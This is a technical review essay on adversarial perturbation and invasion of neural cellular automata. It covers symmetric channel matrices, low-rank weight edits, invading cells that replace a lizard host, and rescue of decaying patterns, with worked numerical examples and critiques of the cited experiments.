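Multiplying zeros by a matrix gives zeros, so dead cells, which hold only zeros, stay dead. For the same reason, the matrix can't add a fixed amount of red to every cell. It has to produce the red from values the cell already holds.

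The researchers also required the matrix to be symmetric, so channel 7 affects channel 3 exactly as strongly as channel 3 affects channel 7. That leaves 136 numbers to train instead of 256, compared with more than 8,000 weights in the host.

### Training the matrix

Training starts from the identity matrix, so at first the host grows its ordinary lizard. The program runs the frozen host under the perturbation, compares the visible picture with the altered lizard, and adjusts the matrix by gradient descent. A random starting matrix would scramble the hidden channels at the first step and probably kill the pattern before the program could get a useful gradient from the error.

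Some training runs start from a seed and others from a fully grown lizard. From a seed, the matrix only has to stop a tail from forming. In a grown lizard, the host is already maintaining a tail, so the matrix has to lower the opacity of the tail's cells until they die, without killing the body. A matrix trained only on seeds might never learn to do this, while one trained only on grown lizards might stop a seed from developing at all, because a seed's state is probably unlike that of most cells in a grown lizard.

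### Six altered lizards

The researchers trained matrices for six targets: the tailless and red lizards from the previous experiment, a blue lizard, and lizards missing limbs or a head. In their videos, the matrices change the pattern towards the target from both kinds of start. The researchers judged the results by eye and did not report an error value for any target.

Adversarial cells had to make up 60% of the cells to turn the lizard red, and even then it later broke down. The matrix succeeds with 136 numbers, even though it does the same thing in every cell at every step, while an adversarial cell runs a whole network and can respond to its neighbours. For this host, direct access to the cells' memory seems to matter much more than the attacker's sophistication.

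A matrix that treats all cells alike may remove only the tail by suppressing some combination of hidden channels that is large in the tail and small elsewhere. The headless lizard fits this idea. It was the least successful of the six because details across the rest of the lizard, including the white markings on its back, disappeared along with the head. The researchers hypothesise that the best matrix their training found suppressed a single "structure" in the states that carried both the shape of the head and the white colouring. If the host stores the two together, a perturbation this simple can't remove one without the other.

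I don't think the videos rule out a duller explanation.

The tail and legs are thin, so a matrix that weakened growth slightly everywhere could erase them first, without any signal specific to the tail. The head is thicker, and removing it would take a stronger weakening that also erased other details. One could settle the question by finding the combination of channels that the trained headless matrix suppresses most and mapping how much of it each cell holds in a normal lizard. A concentration in the head and the white markings would support the researchers' hypothesis, while an even spread would favour general weakening. The article includes no such map.

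### When the perturbation stops

The researchers switched the perturbation off at step 500 and back on at step 1,000, though training had never included such switching. The lizards returned to their normal form once the perturbation stopped, and the tailless one began to regrow its tail immediately. When the perturbation resumed, the lizards changed again. The researchers found no altered form that lasted without the matrix. They attribute this partly to the host's ability to regenerate and suggest that other hosts might recover less well.

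Training scored the picture only while the matrix was acting, so it never rewarded changes that would last after the matrix stopped acting. The recoveries show that the host can repair the changes these six matrices make, but a tailless form that persists on its own might still exist.

A better, more direct way to look for a second stable form would be to optimise a single change to the states and then let the host run undisturbed. *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) describes a similar search on other patterns, for the smallest change to the starting grid that destroys the final pattern and the largest change that leaves it intact. The same method could be applied to a grown lizard, with a tailless lizard several hundred steps later as the target.

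Random changes take less compute than optimised ones but are a weaker test. *Measuring Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) adds random noise once to every number in every cell's final state, runs the NCA for more steps, and uses the NCA's stability to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. A host could stay stable under random noise and still have a weakness that only an optimised change would expose.

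### Scaling and reversing a perturbation

The researchers chose a symmetric matrix because they wanted to be able to adjust and combine perturbations. Any symmetric matrix of real numbers can be written as

A = QΛQᵀ

The columns of Q are the eigenvectors of A, 16 combinations of channels at right angles to one another that A scales without mixing. Λ is a diagonal matrix of the 16 scaling factors, the eigenvalues. In the product QΛQᵀ, which acts from right to left, Qᵀ expresses a cell's state in terms of these combinations, Λ scales each one, and Q converts the result back into channels.

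The article claims that every complex symmetric matrix can be diagonalised, which is too broad. The spectral theorem guarantees this for real symmetric matrices, but *Mathematical and physical aspects of complex symmetric operators* (2014) points out that a complex symmetric matrix can have any Jordan form, so some can't be diagonalised. For example, the matrix with rows (1, i) and (i, −1) squares to zero, and the only diagonalisable matrix that does so is the zero matrix. The error doesn't affect the experiment, because the cells' states and the trained matrix contain only real numbers.

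An eigenvalue of 1 leaves its combination unchanged, so the perturbation consists entirely of the departures from 1. Call these D = Λ − I, where I is the identity matrix, and multiply them by a strength k:

A_k = Q(kD + I)Qᵀ = kQΛQᵀ + (1 − k)QQᵀ = kA + (1 − k)I

The last step uses QQᵀ = I. At k = 1, A_k is the trained perturbation, and at k = 0 it leaves the state unchanged. In between, an eigenvalue λ becomes 1 + k(λ − 1). The final formula gives A_k without computing any eigenvectors, and it is also defined for matrices that aren't symmetric. Symmetry guarantees that the perturbation only stretches and shrinks, which excludes, for example, a matrix that rotates two channels into each other.

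Two channels, p and q, are enough to show what happens when k changes sign. Let the matrix have rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), so that

new p = 0.75p + 0.25q

new q = 0.25p + 0.75q

Adding the two lines shows that p + q stays the same, so one eigenvalue is 1. Subtracting them shows that p − q halves with each step, so the other is 0.5. A cell with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 moves to 0.65 and 0.35, and after a few more steps the two channels are nearly equal.

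At k = −1 the matrix becomes 2I − A, with rows (1.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 1.25). The sum still has an eigenvalue of 1, but the difference, which the trained matrix suppressed, now has an eigenvalue of 1.5 and so grows by half at every step. The same cell moves to 0.95 and 0.05. If nothing else acted on the cell, p would exceed the limit of 3 on the sixth step.

The researchers found much the same with the tailless perturbation. As they lowered k from 1 to 0, the tail became more complete. When they made k negative, the lizard grew a longer tail than normal, which surprised them. As k moved further from zero, the pattern became unstable and eventually grew without bound, which they compared to cancer.

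### How the host's updates change the outcome

On its own, the arithmetic predicts runaway growth at any negative k, however small. The longer tail exists because the host's updates also act at every step and pull the states back towards normal. A rough model of one combination of channels shows how the two effects balance. Suppose its normal level is 1, the host closes a fifth of any gap from that level at each step, and the matrix then multiplies the result by 1 − 0.5k, the same factor as for p − q above. The level settles where the two effects cancel:

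level = 0.2λ / (1 − 0.8λ), with λ = 1 − 0.5k

| Strength k | Factor λ per step | Level at which the combination settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (normal) |
| −0.2 | 1.1 | 1.83 |
| −0.3 | 1.15 | 2.88 |
| −1 | 1.5 | None: it rises to the limit of 3 |

With these invented numbers, a mildly negative k gives a stable excess. The balance fails at k = −0.5, where the matrix adds as much as the host can remove. The model also reproduces the recovery. If the perturbation stops when the level is 0.17, ten steps of the host's updates bring the level back to 0.91.

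The real host is more complicated because its cells skip about half their updates, its response isn't proportional to the error, and a lost tail has to regrow outwards from its base. The limit of 3 restricts the numbers inside each cell but not how many cells are alive, so a perturbation that keeps opacity high at the edge can keep adding cells until the pattern fills the grid.

### Combining two perturbations

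Because each perturbation is a departure from the identity matrix, one can add the departures of two perturbations, A and B, each with its own strength:

I + k_A(A − I) + k_B(B − I) = k_A A + k_B B + (1 − k_A − k_B)I

With both at full strength this comes to A + B − I.

If A and B have the same eigenvectors, the combined matrix multiplies each combination of channels by a + b − 1, where a and b are its eigenvalues under A and B. If A halves a combination and B leaves it unchanged, the combined matrix still halves it, so neither perturbation interferes with the other. If the two perturbations are identical, the result is 2A − I, which is twice as far from the identity as A. In the two-channel example, this matrix multiplies p − q by 0, removing it in a single step.

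Separately trained matrices generally have different eigenvectors, so each can change values that the other leaves unchanged. For example, if A is the matrix from the example and B halves q without changing p, a cell that starts with both channels at 1 keeps both at 1 under A alone and keeps p at 1 under B alone. The matrix A + B − I, which has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), takes the same cell to p = 1 and q = 0.5, then to 0.875 and 0.375, then to 0.75 and about 0.31. The value of p falls because B makes the channels unequal and A then pulls them together.

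The researchers first blended the tailless and legless perturbations, with strengths that summed to 1. The result was largely what they expected, except that the whole lizard drifted vertically across the grid. They then applied both at full strength, which they expected to cause worse disruption, and got nearly the lizard they wanted, without tail or legs, though it still drifted.

The paper doesn't explain the drift. A pattern in an NCA moves when cells keep coming alive along one edge and dying along the opposite one, so the combined matrix has presumably upset the balance between the lizard's upper and lower edges. Each matrix alone didn't cause drift because it was trained to match a target in a fixed place, where any drift would have raised the error, but the combined matrix was never trained.

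The researchers suggested that a combination might be stable if both strengths are positive and add up to no more than 1, because each perturbation they tried on its own was stable at strengths between 0 and 1. The drift at a total of exactly 1 counts against this, unless a moving lizard is still considered stable. They also built an interactive demo for mixing the perturbations and were surprised by how many combinations worked. Patterns were generally more stable when no strength exceeded 1, and negative strengths usually made them less stable.

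This is an empirical finding that the algebra doesn't guarantee. The matrices can be added together, but hundreds of steps through a nonlinear network produce the lizard, and two small changes to the states could easily have produced something unrelated to either target.

### Training the host to follow a signal

*Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* trains the host together with its goal signal, which makes plain addition workable. An encoder turns a chosen goal into a list of numbers, which the program adds to the hidden channels of every living cell at every step. Because the update rule is trained with these additions, it can learn to balance them, which a frozen host can't do.

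One such NCA could turn any of ten emoji into any other. Another grew a salamander that moved up, down, left or right on command, at a trained speed of one cell every eight steps. The salamander stayed intact for thousands of steps, on routes it had never followed in training and on a grid three times as wide. Vertical drift spoiled the combined lizard perturbations, but the salamander shows that an NCA can move a pattern vertically in a controlled way if it is trained to.

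The salamander still moved and roughly kept its shape when each cell had only a 75% chance of updating at each step, even though every cell had updated at every step in training. At 25 to 50%, it lost some of its shape and moved only slightly in the right direction. This suggests that an attacker's signal may not have to reach every cell at every step, at least in a host trained to follow it. No one has tried the equivalent with the lizard matrices, for example by applying them to a random half of the cells.

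### Changing the weights of every cell

Multiplying every cell's state by a matrix A is close to giving every cell the same new update rule, because each perturbed cell ends a step with A × (old state + update). Cavuoti and colleagues changed the rule's weights only in the cells that invade the host. Hartl and colleagues changed the weights in all cells at once, to understand how small changes in development alter an animal's shape. Their method gives much finer control than the matrices did.

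The method comes from the fine-tuning of language models, where it goes by the name of low-rank adaptation. The original weights W₀ stay frozen, and the program adds a change built from a column of numbers a and a row of numbers b:

W = W₀ + βab

Every entry of the product ab is one number from the column times one from the row, so a few numbers can describe a change to a large table of weights. The first layer of this NCA has 96 × 96 = 9,216 weights, and 192 numbers are enough to alter all of them. The second layer needs another 128, which brings the total to 320, or 2.6% of the network's 12,416 parameters. The strength β works much like k in the matrix experiment.

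Hartl and colleagues trained one change for width and one for height on a blue fish that is normally 37 pixels wide and 37 pixels high. The targets were all 25 combinations of five widths and five heights between 25 and 49 pixels. They set β in proportion to the logarithm of the scaling factor, so that doubling and halving the width use equal and opposite values of β. The trained changes also worked at sizes between the targets and somewhat outside their range.

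Reversing the sign and adding the two changes together caused no problems here, although both were risky with the matrices. This is probably because training included sizes above and below normal and applied the width and height changes together, so any interference between them would have raised the error. The lizard matrices were trained one at a time and only at k = 1, so every negative strength and every combination is an extrapolation.

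The same changes could resize the lizard and the fire extinguisher because all these patterns shared the same underlying weights. Hartl and colleagues don't expect such changes to transfer between NCAs trained independently, because two networks can do the same job with their hidden channels in a different order. For the same reason, the tailless matrix would probably fail on a second lizard host trained from a different random start. But an attacker with access to a common base model might be able to prepare one change and use it on many hosts derived from it.

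Hartl and colleagues then looked for useful changes without training for them. They fitted adjustments of the same base weights to about 25,000 emoji images and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these adjustments varied most. Moving the weights along the first direction changed a pattern's width, and along the second its height. They found other directions by comparing group averages. For example, subtracting the average adjustment for ordinary patterns from the average for patterns made of two matching halves gave a direction that split other patterns into two copies. Moving in the reverse direction could merge split patterns, with some loss of detail.

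Like the headless matrix, directions extracted from the fitted adjustments tended to have side effects. Those for width and height also changed brightness, and one that added a black outline also shrank the pattern. The extracted width and height directions resized the pattern, as the trained ones did, but their similarity to the trained ones was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Quite different changes to the weights can evidently produce the same visible change.

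Regeneration was much harder to control than size. The team trained a low-rank change to make a non-regenerating NCA repair damage, but the NCA barely improved. Training a new adjustment from the common base, with damage included, produced a pattern that repaired itself better. They then took the difference between this adjustment and the ordinary one for the same pattern and added it to another pattern's weights, but the result was largely dysfunctional.

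## Invading cells that spread from a small patch and replace the host

Cavuoti and colleagues put new weights into a few cells, in one test only a single cell, and let them multiply until they had replaced the host. This avoided having to reach every cell to change its weights. They wanted to overcome a weakness of the earlier lizard attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, where the adversarial cells could not spread. Turning the lizard red therefore required 60% of the cells to be adversarial, and replacing that many cells in a living body would be difficult.

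### Two rules on one grid

In the earlier attack, a cell ran the same rule for as long as it was adversarial. One type of cell can grow at the expense of another only if cells can change type during the run. The two-rule model allows this by giving each cell a second opacity. Each cell holds 17 numbers: three for colour, 12 hidden channels, a host opacity and an invader opacity. A cell is a mature host cell and runs the host's network if its host opacity is above 0.1, and is a mature invader and runs the invader's network if its invader opacity is above 0.1.

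No cell can be mature in both types. New cells of a type can grow only next to mature cells of that type, so invaders can't appear away from existing invaders. If both of a cell's opacities are below 0.1 and it touches mature cells of both types, each network computes an update and the cell receives the average. Cavuoti and colleagues describe this as two kinds of cells fighting for control of one spot.

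They chose the average so that neither rule would have a built-in advantage, and they point out that two identical rules then behave like a single one. This holds for the colours and hidden channels, because averaging two equal updates gives the same update. Each opacity gets half the usual change, so the total changes by the usual amount. The match is less exact for maturity, because a cell with 0.06 in each opacity has a total of 0.12, which would make it mature in the ordinary model but not in this one. This discrepancy affects only cells on the border between the types and probably matters little.

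The model adds the two opacities and passes the total to the network in place of the single opacity, partly because the frozen host network has only one opacity input. As a result, a cell can't directly read its neighbours' types from its inputs. The researchers also considered a weighted sum, which would have favoured one of the rules, and a random choice between the two opacities, for which they saw no good biological interpretation.

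Each network is also restricted to changing only its own type's opacity, because otherwise an invader could trivially kill host cells. Under these constraints, a mature cell runs only one network, so the restriction matters mainly at contested spots, where both networks act on the same cell. Without it, the invader's network could push the host opacity there far below zero and win every contest. The invader's network can still change the colours and hidden channels, which the two types share.

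Sinapayen's *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata* describes the model as two sets of rules, explicitly encoded with hand-designed constraints. This limits the result, because the researchers decided in advance what counts as a type and how a cell can pass from one type to the other, and they don't report how the takeover would change if they changed either choice.

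### One contested cell

Suppose a host cell lies on the border of an invaded patch, with three host cells in the column to its left and three invaders in the column to its right. The host cells on the left have an opacity of 1 and the invaders have 0.95. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Because the cell perceives only totals, its horizontal opacity difference is

(1 + 2 + 1) × (0.95 − 1) = −0.2

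which is close to what it would perceive deep inside a healthy body. If it perceived host opacity alone, the invaders would look like empty space and the difference would be −4, the same as at the edge of a wound. Adding the opacities therefore hides the invasion from whatever repair response the host has. The cell still perceives the invaders' colours and hidden channels, and at this stage these are the invaders' main means of influencing it.

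The table follows the cell through three updates, assuming that it skips none of them.

| Update | Network acting on the cell | Host opacity | Invader opacity | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.90 | 0 | Mature host |
| 1 | Host | 0.50 | 0 | Mature host |
| 2 | Host | 0.06 | 0 | Contested |
| 3 | Average of both | 0.08 | 0.16 | Mature invader |

In the third update, the host's network outputs an increase of 0.04 for the host opacity, and the invader's network outputs an increase of 0.32 for the invader opacity. The cell applies half of each, so the host opacity rises to 0.08 and the invader opacity rises to 0.16. Only the invader opacity is above 0.1, so the cell runs only the invader's network from the next step. The shared channels also change by the average of the two networks' outputs. If the host's network outputs −0.2 for red and the invader's outputs +0.6, the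 cell's red value rises by 0.2.

If the host had proposed +0.30 and the invader +0.10, the opacities would have been 0.21 and 0.05, and the host would have kept the spot.

But there was a contest only because the host's own network had already lowered the cell's host opacity from 0.90 to 0.06. A mature host cell remains a host cell until its own network makes it transparent, however many invaders surround it. Invaders could grow into the empty space around the lizard without killing any host cells, but that would spoil the outline. To spread within the body, they have to hold states that lead the host's network to shut down its own cells. Cavuoti and colleagues call this apoptosis, the biological term for a cell's orderly self-destruction.

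The experiments show that the host cells die but don't identify the signal that kills them. One candidate is the signal that stops host cells from growing past the lizard's outline. Every host needs a signal like this to keep its pattern from filling the grid, and invaders might reproduce that signal inside the body. One could test this by comparing the hidden channels along the advancing front with those at the outline of a normal lizard.

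At a contested spot, the invader also has more direct access to the host's memory than a fixed adversarial cell had. Half of each change to the hidden channels there comes from the invader's network, and the host's network reads those channels at the next step. If a contest lasts several steps, the invader can alter the memory that the host's next proposal depends on.

*Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, 2025) compares the takeover to introducing viruses into a host. The invaders do spread from a few cells, as viruses can, but a virus reproduces by using the machinery of a living cell, while an invader in this model has its own rule and occupies a host cell's place only after that cell has become almost transparent.

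Both types of cell are under the same constraints, so host cells could in principle retake lost ground. The invader has an advantage because gradient descent trained its rule against one particular host, whose weights stay fixed. In Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, by contrast, every rule on the grid keeps learning during the run.

### Training the invaders to spread

When Cavuoti and colleagues first trained the invading cells only to match the target picture, the invaders never took over the organism. The paper doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that killing a host cell leaves a gap, which raises the picture error until an invader fills it and takes on the right colour. Small changes to the weights would then increase the error before reducing it, and gradient descent is bad at crossing such a barrier.

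The remedy was to add a penalty for surviving host cells:

L = L_target + λN_old

L_target measures the distance from the target picture, N_old is the number of host cells left, and λ sets how strongly N_old affects the loss. In practice, the program sums the host opacity over the whole grid instead of counting cells. A count changes only when a cell's opacity crosses the threshold of 0.1, so a slight change in the network's weights usually leaves it the same, which gives gradient descent no gradient to use. With the sum, a drop in one cell's opacity from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the loss.

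This produced a new problem. Just after the injection almost every cell is still a host cell, so the penalty is very large, and training accepted a worse picture in return for faster replacement. Scoring the grid only after a long delay would remove the pressure to hurry, but then the invaders could learn to destroy the picture and rebuild it before anyone measured the error. The researchers therefore added up the loss over a range of steps and let both weights depend on the step n:

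L = Σ [λ₁(n) L_target(n) + λ₂(n) N_old(n)]

Two hypothetical invader rules show how much the choice matters. The gradual rule keeps the picture nearly intact as it spreads, while the destructive rule wipes out most of the host at once and then rebuilds the picture. The program scores both rules 20, 60 and 100 steps after injection, using the surviving share of the host as N_old.

| | Gradual rule | Destructive rule |
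|---|---|---|
| Picture error at the three steps | 0.02, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.01 |
| Surviving share of the host | 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0 |
| Total loss, penalty fixed at 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Loss at the last step only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total loss, penalty of 0, then 0.1, then 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

A fixed penalty favours the destructive rule, while a penalty that rises from zero favours the gradual rule by a wide margin. Scoring only the last step does not distinguish between them. The paper gives the form of the loss but not the schedules, so the rising penalty is only one possible schedule.

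Adversarial cells trained only for a different picture didn't multiply and displace their neighbours. They began to do so only after the researchers rewarded the disappearance of the host. The experiments therefore show that gradient descent can find a rule that spreads and replaces this kind of host, but not that training for a different picture tends to produce one.

### Three changes of appearance

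Cavuoti and colleagues first tried to change an organism's appearance. They let hosts trained to hold their pattern indefinitely grow for 60 steps, then placed a 2 × 2 square of invaders at a random position inside each one and trained only the invaders' rule. They set three targets, which they ranked in increasing order of difficulty: turning a green lizard red, which changes only its colour; removing a lizard's tail, which changes only its shape; and turning a bug into a butterfly, which changes both dramatically.

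The invaders took over the whole organism in all three cases. They adjusted the colours and the outline while they were still spreading, as the loss had encouraged. The researchers found shape harder to alter than colour because the invaders have to replace the host cells before they can remove the tail.

Red was the harder target for adversarial cells that can't spread, because they had to make host cells produce it. Invaders colour themselves and only need the host's cells to die. That is true for any target, so once training produces a way to kill host cells, the rest is mostly the ordinary problem of growing a picture from an unusual starting state.

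That second part may be fairly easy. Sinapayen trained an NCA to grow a fish from an egg, then gave it other starting material, including noise and unrelated images, and it turned all of it into fish. The model was different and had only one rule on the grid, but the result suggests that a rule can build its own picture out of states that another rule left behind.

The red lizard is therefore weak evidence about the host's flexibility. The few red host cells in the earlier experiment showed that the host's network could produce red. After a takeover, no host cells remain, so the lizard's color can't show what the host's network can produce. The only weakness demonstrated in the host is that its cells can be induced to die.

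Taking over the whole organism also leaves no host cells to pull the pattern back, as they did when the adversarial cells were fixed. In the published sequences, the altered organisms are still in place at step 500, 440 steps after the injection. The change is also harder to reverse. Most digits returned to the right answer when the researchers removed the adversarial cells, but removing them from an organism made entirely of invaders would leave an empty grid.

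The researchers show each takeover in pictures and videos but don't report a success rate over many random patch positions. The position could matter, because a patch in the middle of the body has less distance to cover than one at the tip of the tail and encounters different host states as it spreads.

A host trained to repair damage as well as hold its pattern would be a harder test for invading cells, because it might refill the spot left by a dying cell before an invader could. Hosts trained alone on an empty grid may also be unusually easy to invade. Stovold found that two such organisms often lose their proper boundaries when they grow close together, even though neither is adversarial.

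### From a patch to scattered cells

An attacker or a doctor may not be able to place new cells precisely, so Cavuoti and colleagues compared the compact square with a "spray pattern", in which invaders replace a random share of the cells all over the body. Training from a square was much harder, but rules that could take over from a square also generalised well to spray patterns. Rules trained on spray patterns did not generalise to squares.

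In the videos in *Changing static properties*, the rule that removes the lizard's tail works when it starts from a single cell, a quarter of the number used in training. The rule that turns the bug into a butterfly works when it starts from either 1% or 10% of cells, in random positions.

The distance that invaders have to travel can explain the direction of the generalisation. When invaders make up a share p of the cells at random, the average distance from a point in the body to the nearest invader is roughly 1/(2√p) cells, which is 5 cells at 1% and about 1.6 at 10%. Each invader has to convert only a small area before it meets others, so training on scattered invaders never includes a front that advances through most of a body with a large, intact host still ahead of it. Invaders that start as a square have to produce such a front. Because the square's position is random, the front passes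 through every part of the host over the course of training, so the rule also learns to deal with the local surroundings that a scattered invader would meet.

The red lizard was the easiest of the three to train, but its invaders worked least well from other starting arrangements. The researchers think training finished after too few updates to expose the rule to enough different patterns. If they are right, continuing to train after the loss is low should make the red invaders more robust. This would be easy to check, but they don't report trying it.

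### Rescuing patterns that decay

In a second set of experiments, the invaders had to preserve the host's own picture, an aim that Cavuoti and colleagues describe as stopping ageing. They took rules that grow a lizard, a butterfly and a firework but can't maintain them, like the simplest rules of Mordvintsev and colleagues, and injected invaders at step 60, when each pattern had just reached its target.

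This was much harder than changing a stable organism's appearance, because the invaders had to finish before the pattern they were replacing fell apart.

| Host | Begins to decay near step | Steps left after injection | Invaders at the start of training runs | Also worked from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 200 | 140 | 3 × 3 square | 1% scattered |
| Butterfly | 120 | 60 | 3% scattered | 1% scattered |
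| Firework | 140 | 80 | About 50% scattered | – |

The lizard was the easiest host. For the butterfly, training from a square failed, but scattering invaders over 3% of the cells was enough. The butterfly decays by vanishing, and the invaders took over just as it vanished. The firework decays by exploding outwards, and rescuing it required about half of the cells.

In each case, the surviving picture consists of invading cells, which replace the host and grow the same picture with a rule that maintains it. They don't repair the host's rule or enable host cells to maintain the pattern. The comparison with treating an ageing body therefore applies only to treatments that replace the body's cells.

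A useful control would have been to inject cells from an ordinary rule trained to grow a lasting butterfly, but never trained against the host. When the host disappears on its own, such cells might fill the space without any ability to overcome it. If they did, the butterfly result would show regrowth more than takeover. The same kind of control cells would probably fail against the firework, whose host cells have to be stopped.

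### Time left and manner of decay

From these three cases, Cavuoti and colleagues hypothesise that the longer an organism takes to decay, the fewer invaders are needed at the start. The lizard fits this when compared with either of the others, but the butterfly and the firework contradict it. The invaders had only 60 steps in the butterfly and had to replace 3% of its cells at the start, while in the firework they had 80 steps and had to replace about 50%. If time were the only factor, the firework should have required a smaller share.

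The researchers' explanation of the firework is better than their general hypothesis. They name two factors: the firework explodes, whereas the butterfly vanishes, and it gives the invaders less time than the lizard does. A vanishing host helps the invaders because its opacity falls without any outside signal, and nearby invaders can take every spot it gives up. The cells of an exploding host stay opaque and keep growing into new spots, so the invaders have to overcome them before the explosion starts or catch up with a growing edge.

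Time also matters, and a rough calculation shows why a square might be enough for the lizard but not for the butterfly. Suppose a pattern is 40 cells wide and the invaders start at one side. To cross it before decay, they have to advance one cell every 3.5 steps in the lizard and every 1.5 steps in the butterfly. If cells skip about half of their updates, as in the original model, a cell waits two steps on average for each update, and it may need several updates to lose its host opacity and gain the invader's. Only the lizard's pace therefore looks feasible. Scattering the invaders removes most of the distance, since at 3% the nearest one is about three cells away on average.

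The butterfly may have needed scattered cells for another reason. The program compares the picture with a target in a fixed place, but the square starts at a random position. Once the host has vanished, only the invaders' states contain information about where the body was. A single small patch might grow a perfect butterfly several cells to one side of the target, while cells scattered over the whole body preserve a rough outline. Checking whether failed runs from a square produce displaced butterflies would test this guess.

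The percentages are the shares of invaders at which training succeeded, and a trained rule can need fewer for a rescue. The butterfly rule was trained with 3% but, according to *Changing static properties*, works perfectly well with 1%. The firework rule might also work with well under 50%, but the page shows no such run.

The three hosts differ in picture, lifetime and manner of decay all at once, so the data can't separate these factors. To vary time alone, one could keep a single host and inject the invaders at step 30, 60 or 90. To vary the manner of decay, one could train many lizards with the simplest procedure, since Mordvintsev and colleagues observed that separate runs of it lead to very different long-term behaviour. One could then pick out some lizards that vanish and some that explode at about the same step, and find the smallest starting share of invaders that rescues each.

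### The distance between host and invader weights

In the experiments so far, training was free to choose any weights for the invaders, and these often ended up very different from the host's. Cavuoti and colleagues saw this as a problem for biology, where one would like to edit a cell as little as possible. They therefore looked for invaders whose weights are a small step away from the host's:

w_new = w_old + Δw

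They added the squared length of that step to the loss:

L = L_target + λ₁N_old + λ₂|Δw|²

|Δw|² is the sum of the squared changes over all the weights, of which the original model has about 8,000. The new term pulls each weight back towards its value in the host, and pulls harder the further away it is.

The test was to turn the green lizard red with smaller and smaller starting shares of invaders. The researchers trained the invaders in four ways, starting from either random weights or an exact copy of the host's weights, each with and without the penalty (λ₂ = 0.01). Every run continued until the loss fell below 0.01, when the picture looked identical to the target.

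Besides the length of Δw, they measured cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If the host's and the invader's weights have the same overall length ℓ, the two measures are linked by

|Δw| = ℓ√(2 − 2cos)

A similarity of 0.99 then corresponds to a step of about 0.14ℓ, a similarity of 0.9 to 0.45ℓ, and a similarity of 0 to 1.41ℓ. When the lengths differ, the similarity alone doesn't determine the length of the step. For example, doubling every weight leaves the similarity at exactly 1, although the step is as long as the original list of weights and the network behaves quite differently.

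With the penalty, training found invaders with weights close to the host's even from a random start. Two random lists of 8,000 numbers typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.01 of zero, so these invaders began with weights essentially unrelated to the host's. If only the runs that started from a copy of the host had ended close to it, the explanation might have been that training stopped before the weights had moved far.

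A slightly altered version of the host's rule can therefore be enough to kill unaltered host cells, replace them and produce a red lizard. Hartl and colleagues got a compatible result by reshaping whole patterns with restricted changes to the weights, but they changed every cell, so the altered cells had no unaltered ones to compete with.

Networks with very different weights can behave identically. For example, reordering the 128 units in the middle of the network, along with their connections, can produce a large distance by both measures without changing what the network does. Invaders trained from random weights without a penalty may therefore be more similar to the host than their distances suggest. A small distance is more informative because it proves that a small change is enough, though it doesn't show that the change is the smallest possible, since training stopped at the first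 weights that passed.

Measuring the size of an edit with a squared penalty favours many tiny changes over a few large ones. Changing 100 weights by 0.1 each gives a penalty of 100 × 0.01 = 1, whereas changing one weight by 2 gives a penalty of 4. If the aim is to alter as few genes as possible, the single change may well be the better edit. A penalty on the sum of the absolute changes would be closer to that aim, because it tends to leave most weights exactly as they were.

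Cavuoti and colleagues relate the large effects of small changes to chaos, noting that systems that apply a rule repeatedly are often very sensitive to their parameters. They compare this with humans and chimpanzees, who share about 99% of their DNA. But they don't measure chaos in these hosts, and a lizard that returns to its shape after a disturbance isn't behaving chaotically in the usual sense. Small changes might have large effects simply because they accumulate. If altered weights add 0.01 to a cell's red value at each update, and the rest of the rule doesn't counteract it, the value rises by 1 over 100 updates, enough to go from no red to full red.

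Gradient descent also optimized these changes to work. Random changes of the same length might have no visible effect or might break the pattern. Without a comparison to random changes, the result doesn't show how often an accidental change to the host's rule would produce an invader.

The measurements also showed a trade-off. As the researchers reduced the starting share of invaders, the step |Δw| grew and the cosine similarity fell. An intervention can be minimal in how many cells it replaces or in how much it alters each one, and for this lizard, replacing fewer cells meant altering each one more. This is plausible, because invaders that start in many places can leave more of the body unchanged for longer, while those that start in a few have to spread through the entire host. The trade-off might be different for the tailless lizard or the butterfly, where even a large starting group has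 to change the outline. The researchers measured the distance only for the red lizard, the easiest target to train.

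## Cells that are faulty or use a different signal code, but are not hostile

Gradient descent trained every adversarial cell described so far to mislead or kill one particular host. Cells can also do harm without such training. A cell may fail at random and work again at the next step, break permanently, or work properly while its neighbours misread its signals. The harm these cells do is a baseline for judging how much the adversarial training adds.

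### Random failures in trained NCAs

Skipped updates are the mildest random failure, and most NCAs are trained with them. Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, trained Growing NCAs to draw a flower or a heart. When cells skipped half their updates, all ten training runs produced a good picture. When every cell updated at every step, only three of ten did, although four retrainings at lower learning rates succeeded. All ten rules trained with skipping held their picture for 4,096 steps when run without it.

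However, training with skipped updates did not enable cells to replace missing parts. Zuo and colleagues compared three training methods, all with half the updates skipped, and measured how much of the error caused by damage each resulting rule removed within 80 steps.

| Training | Kept the picture for 4,096 steps | Recovery, flower | Recovery, heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the seed only | 2 of 10 | −46% | −46% |
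| With a pool of earlier outputs | 10 of 10 | −7% | +4% |
| With a pool and circular damage | 10 of 10 | +85% | +99% |

In these runs, the pool made the pattern persist, and training with damage made it regrow. Spitznagel and Keuper's comparison had not separated these two effects.

Random noise in the cells' states is a harsher test. Milite, Caravagna and Sottoriva (2025), in *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata*, grew six emoji with rules that had not been trained on damage, disturbed each picture once, and measured the error after 100 recovery steps. They compared an ordinary NCA with a mixture, in which each cell randomly picks one of six networks at each step, with probabilities that depend on the cell's state. The version of the mixture shown below also feeds random numbers into the networks. The figures are averages over the six emoji.

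| Disturbance | Error, one rule | Error, six rules with random input |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on 10% of pixels | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| Noise on 25% of pixels | 0.051 | 0.019 |
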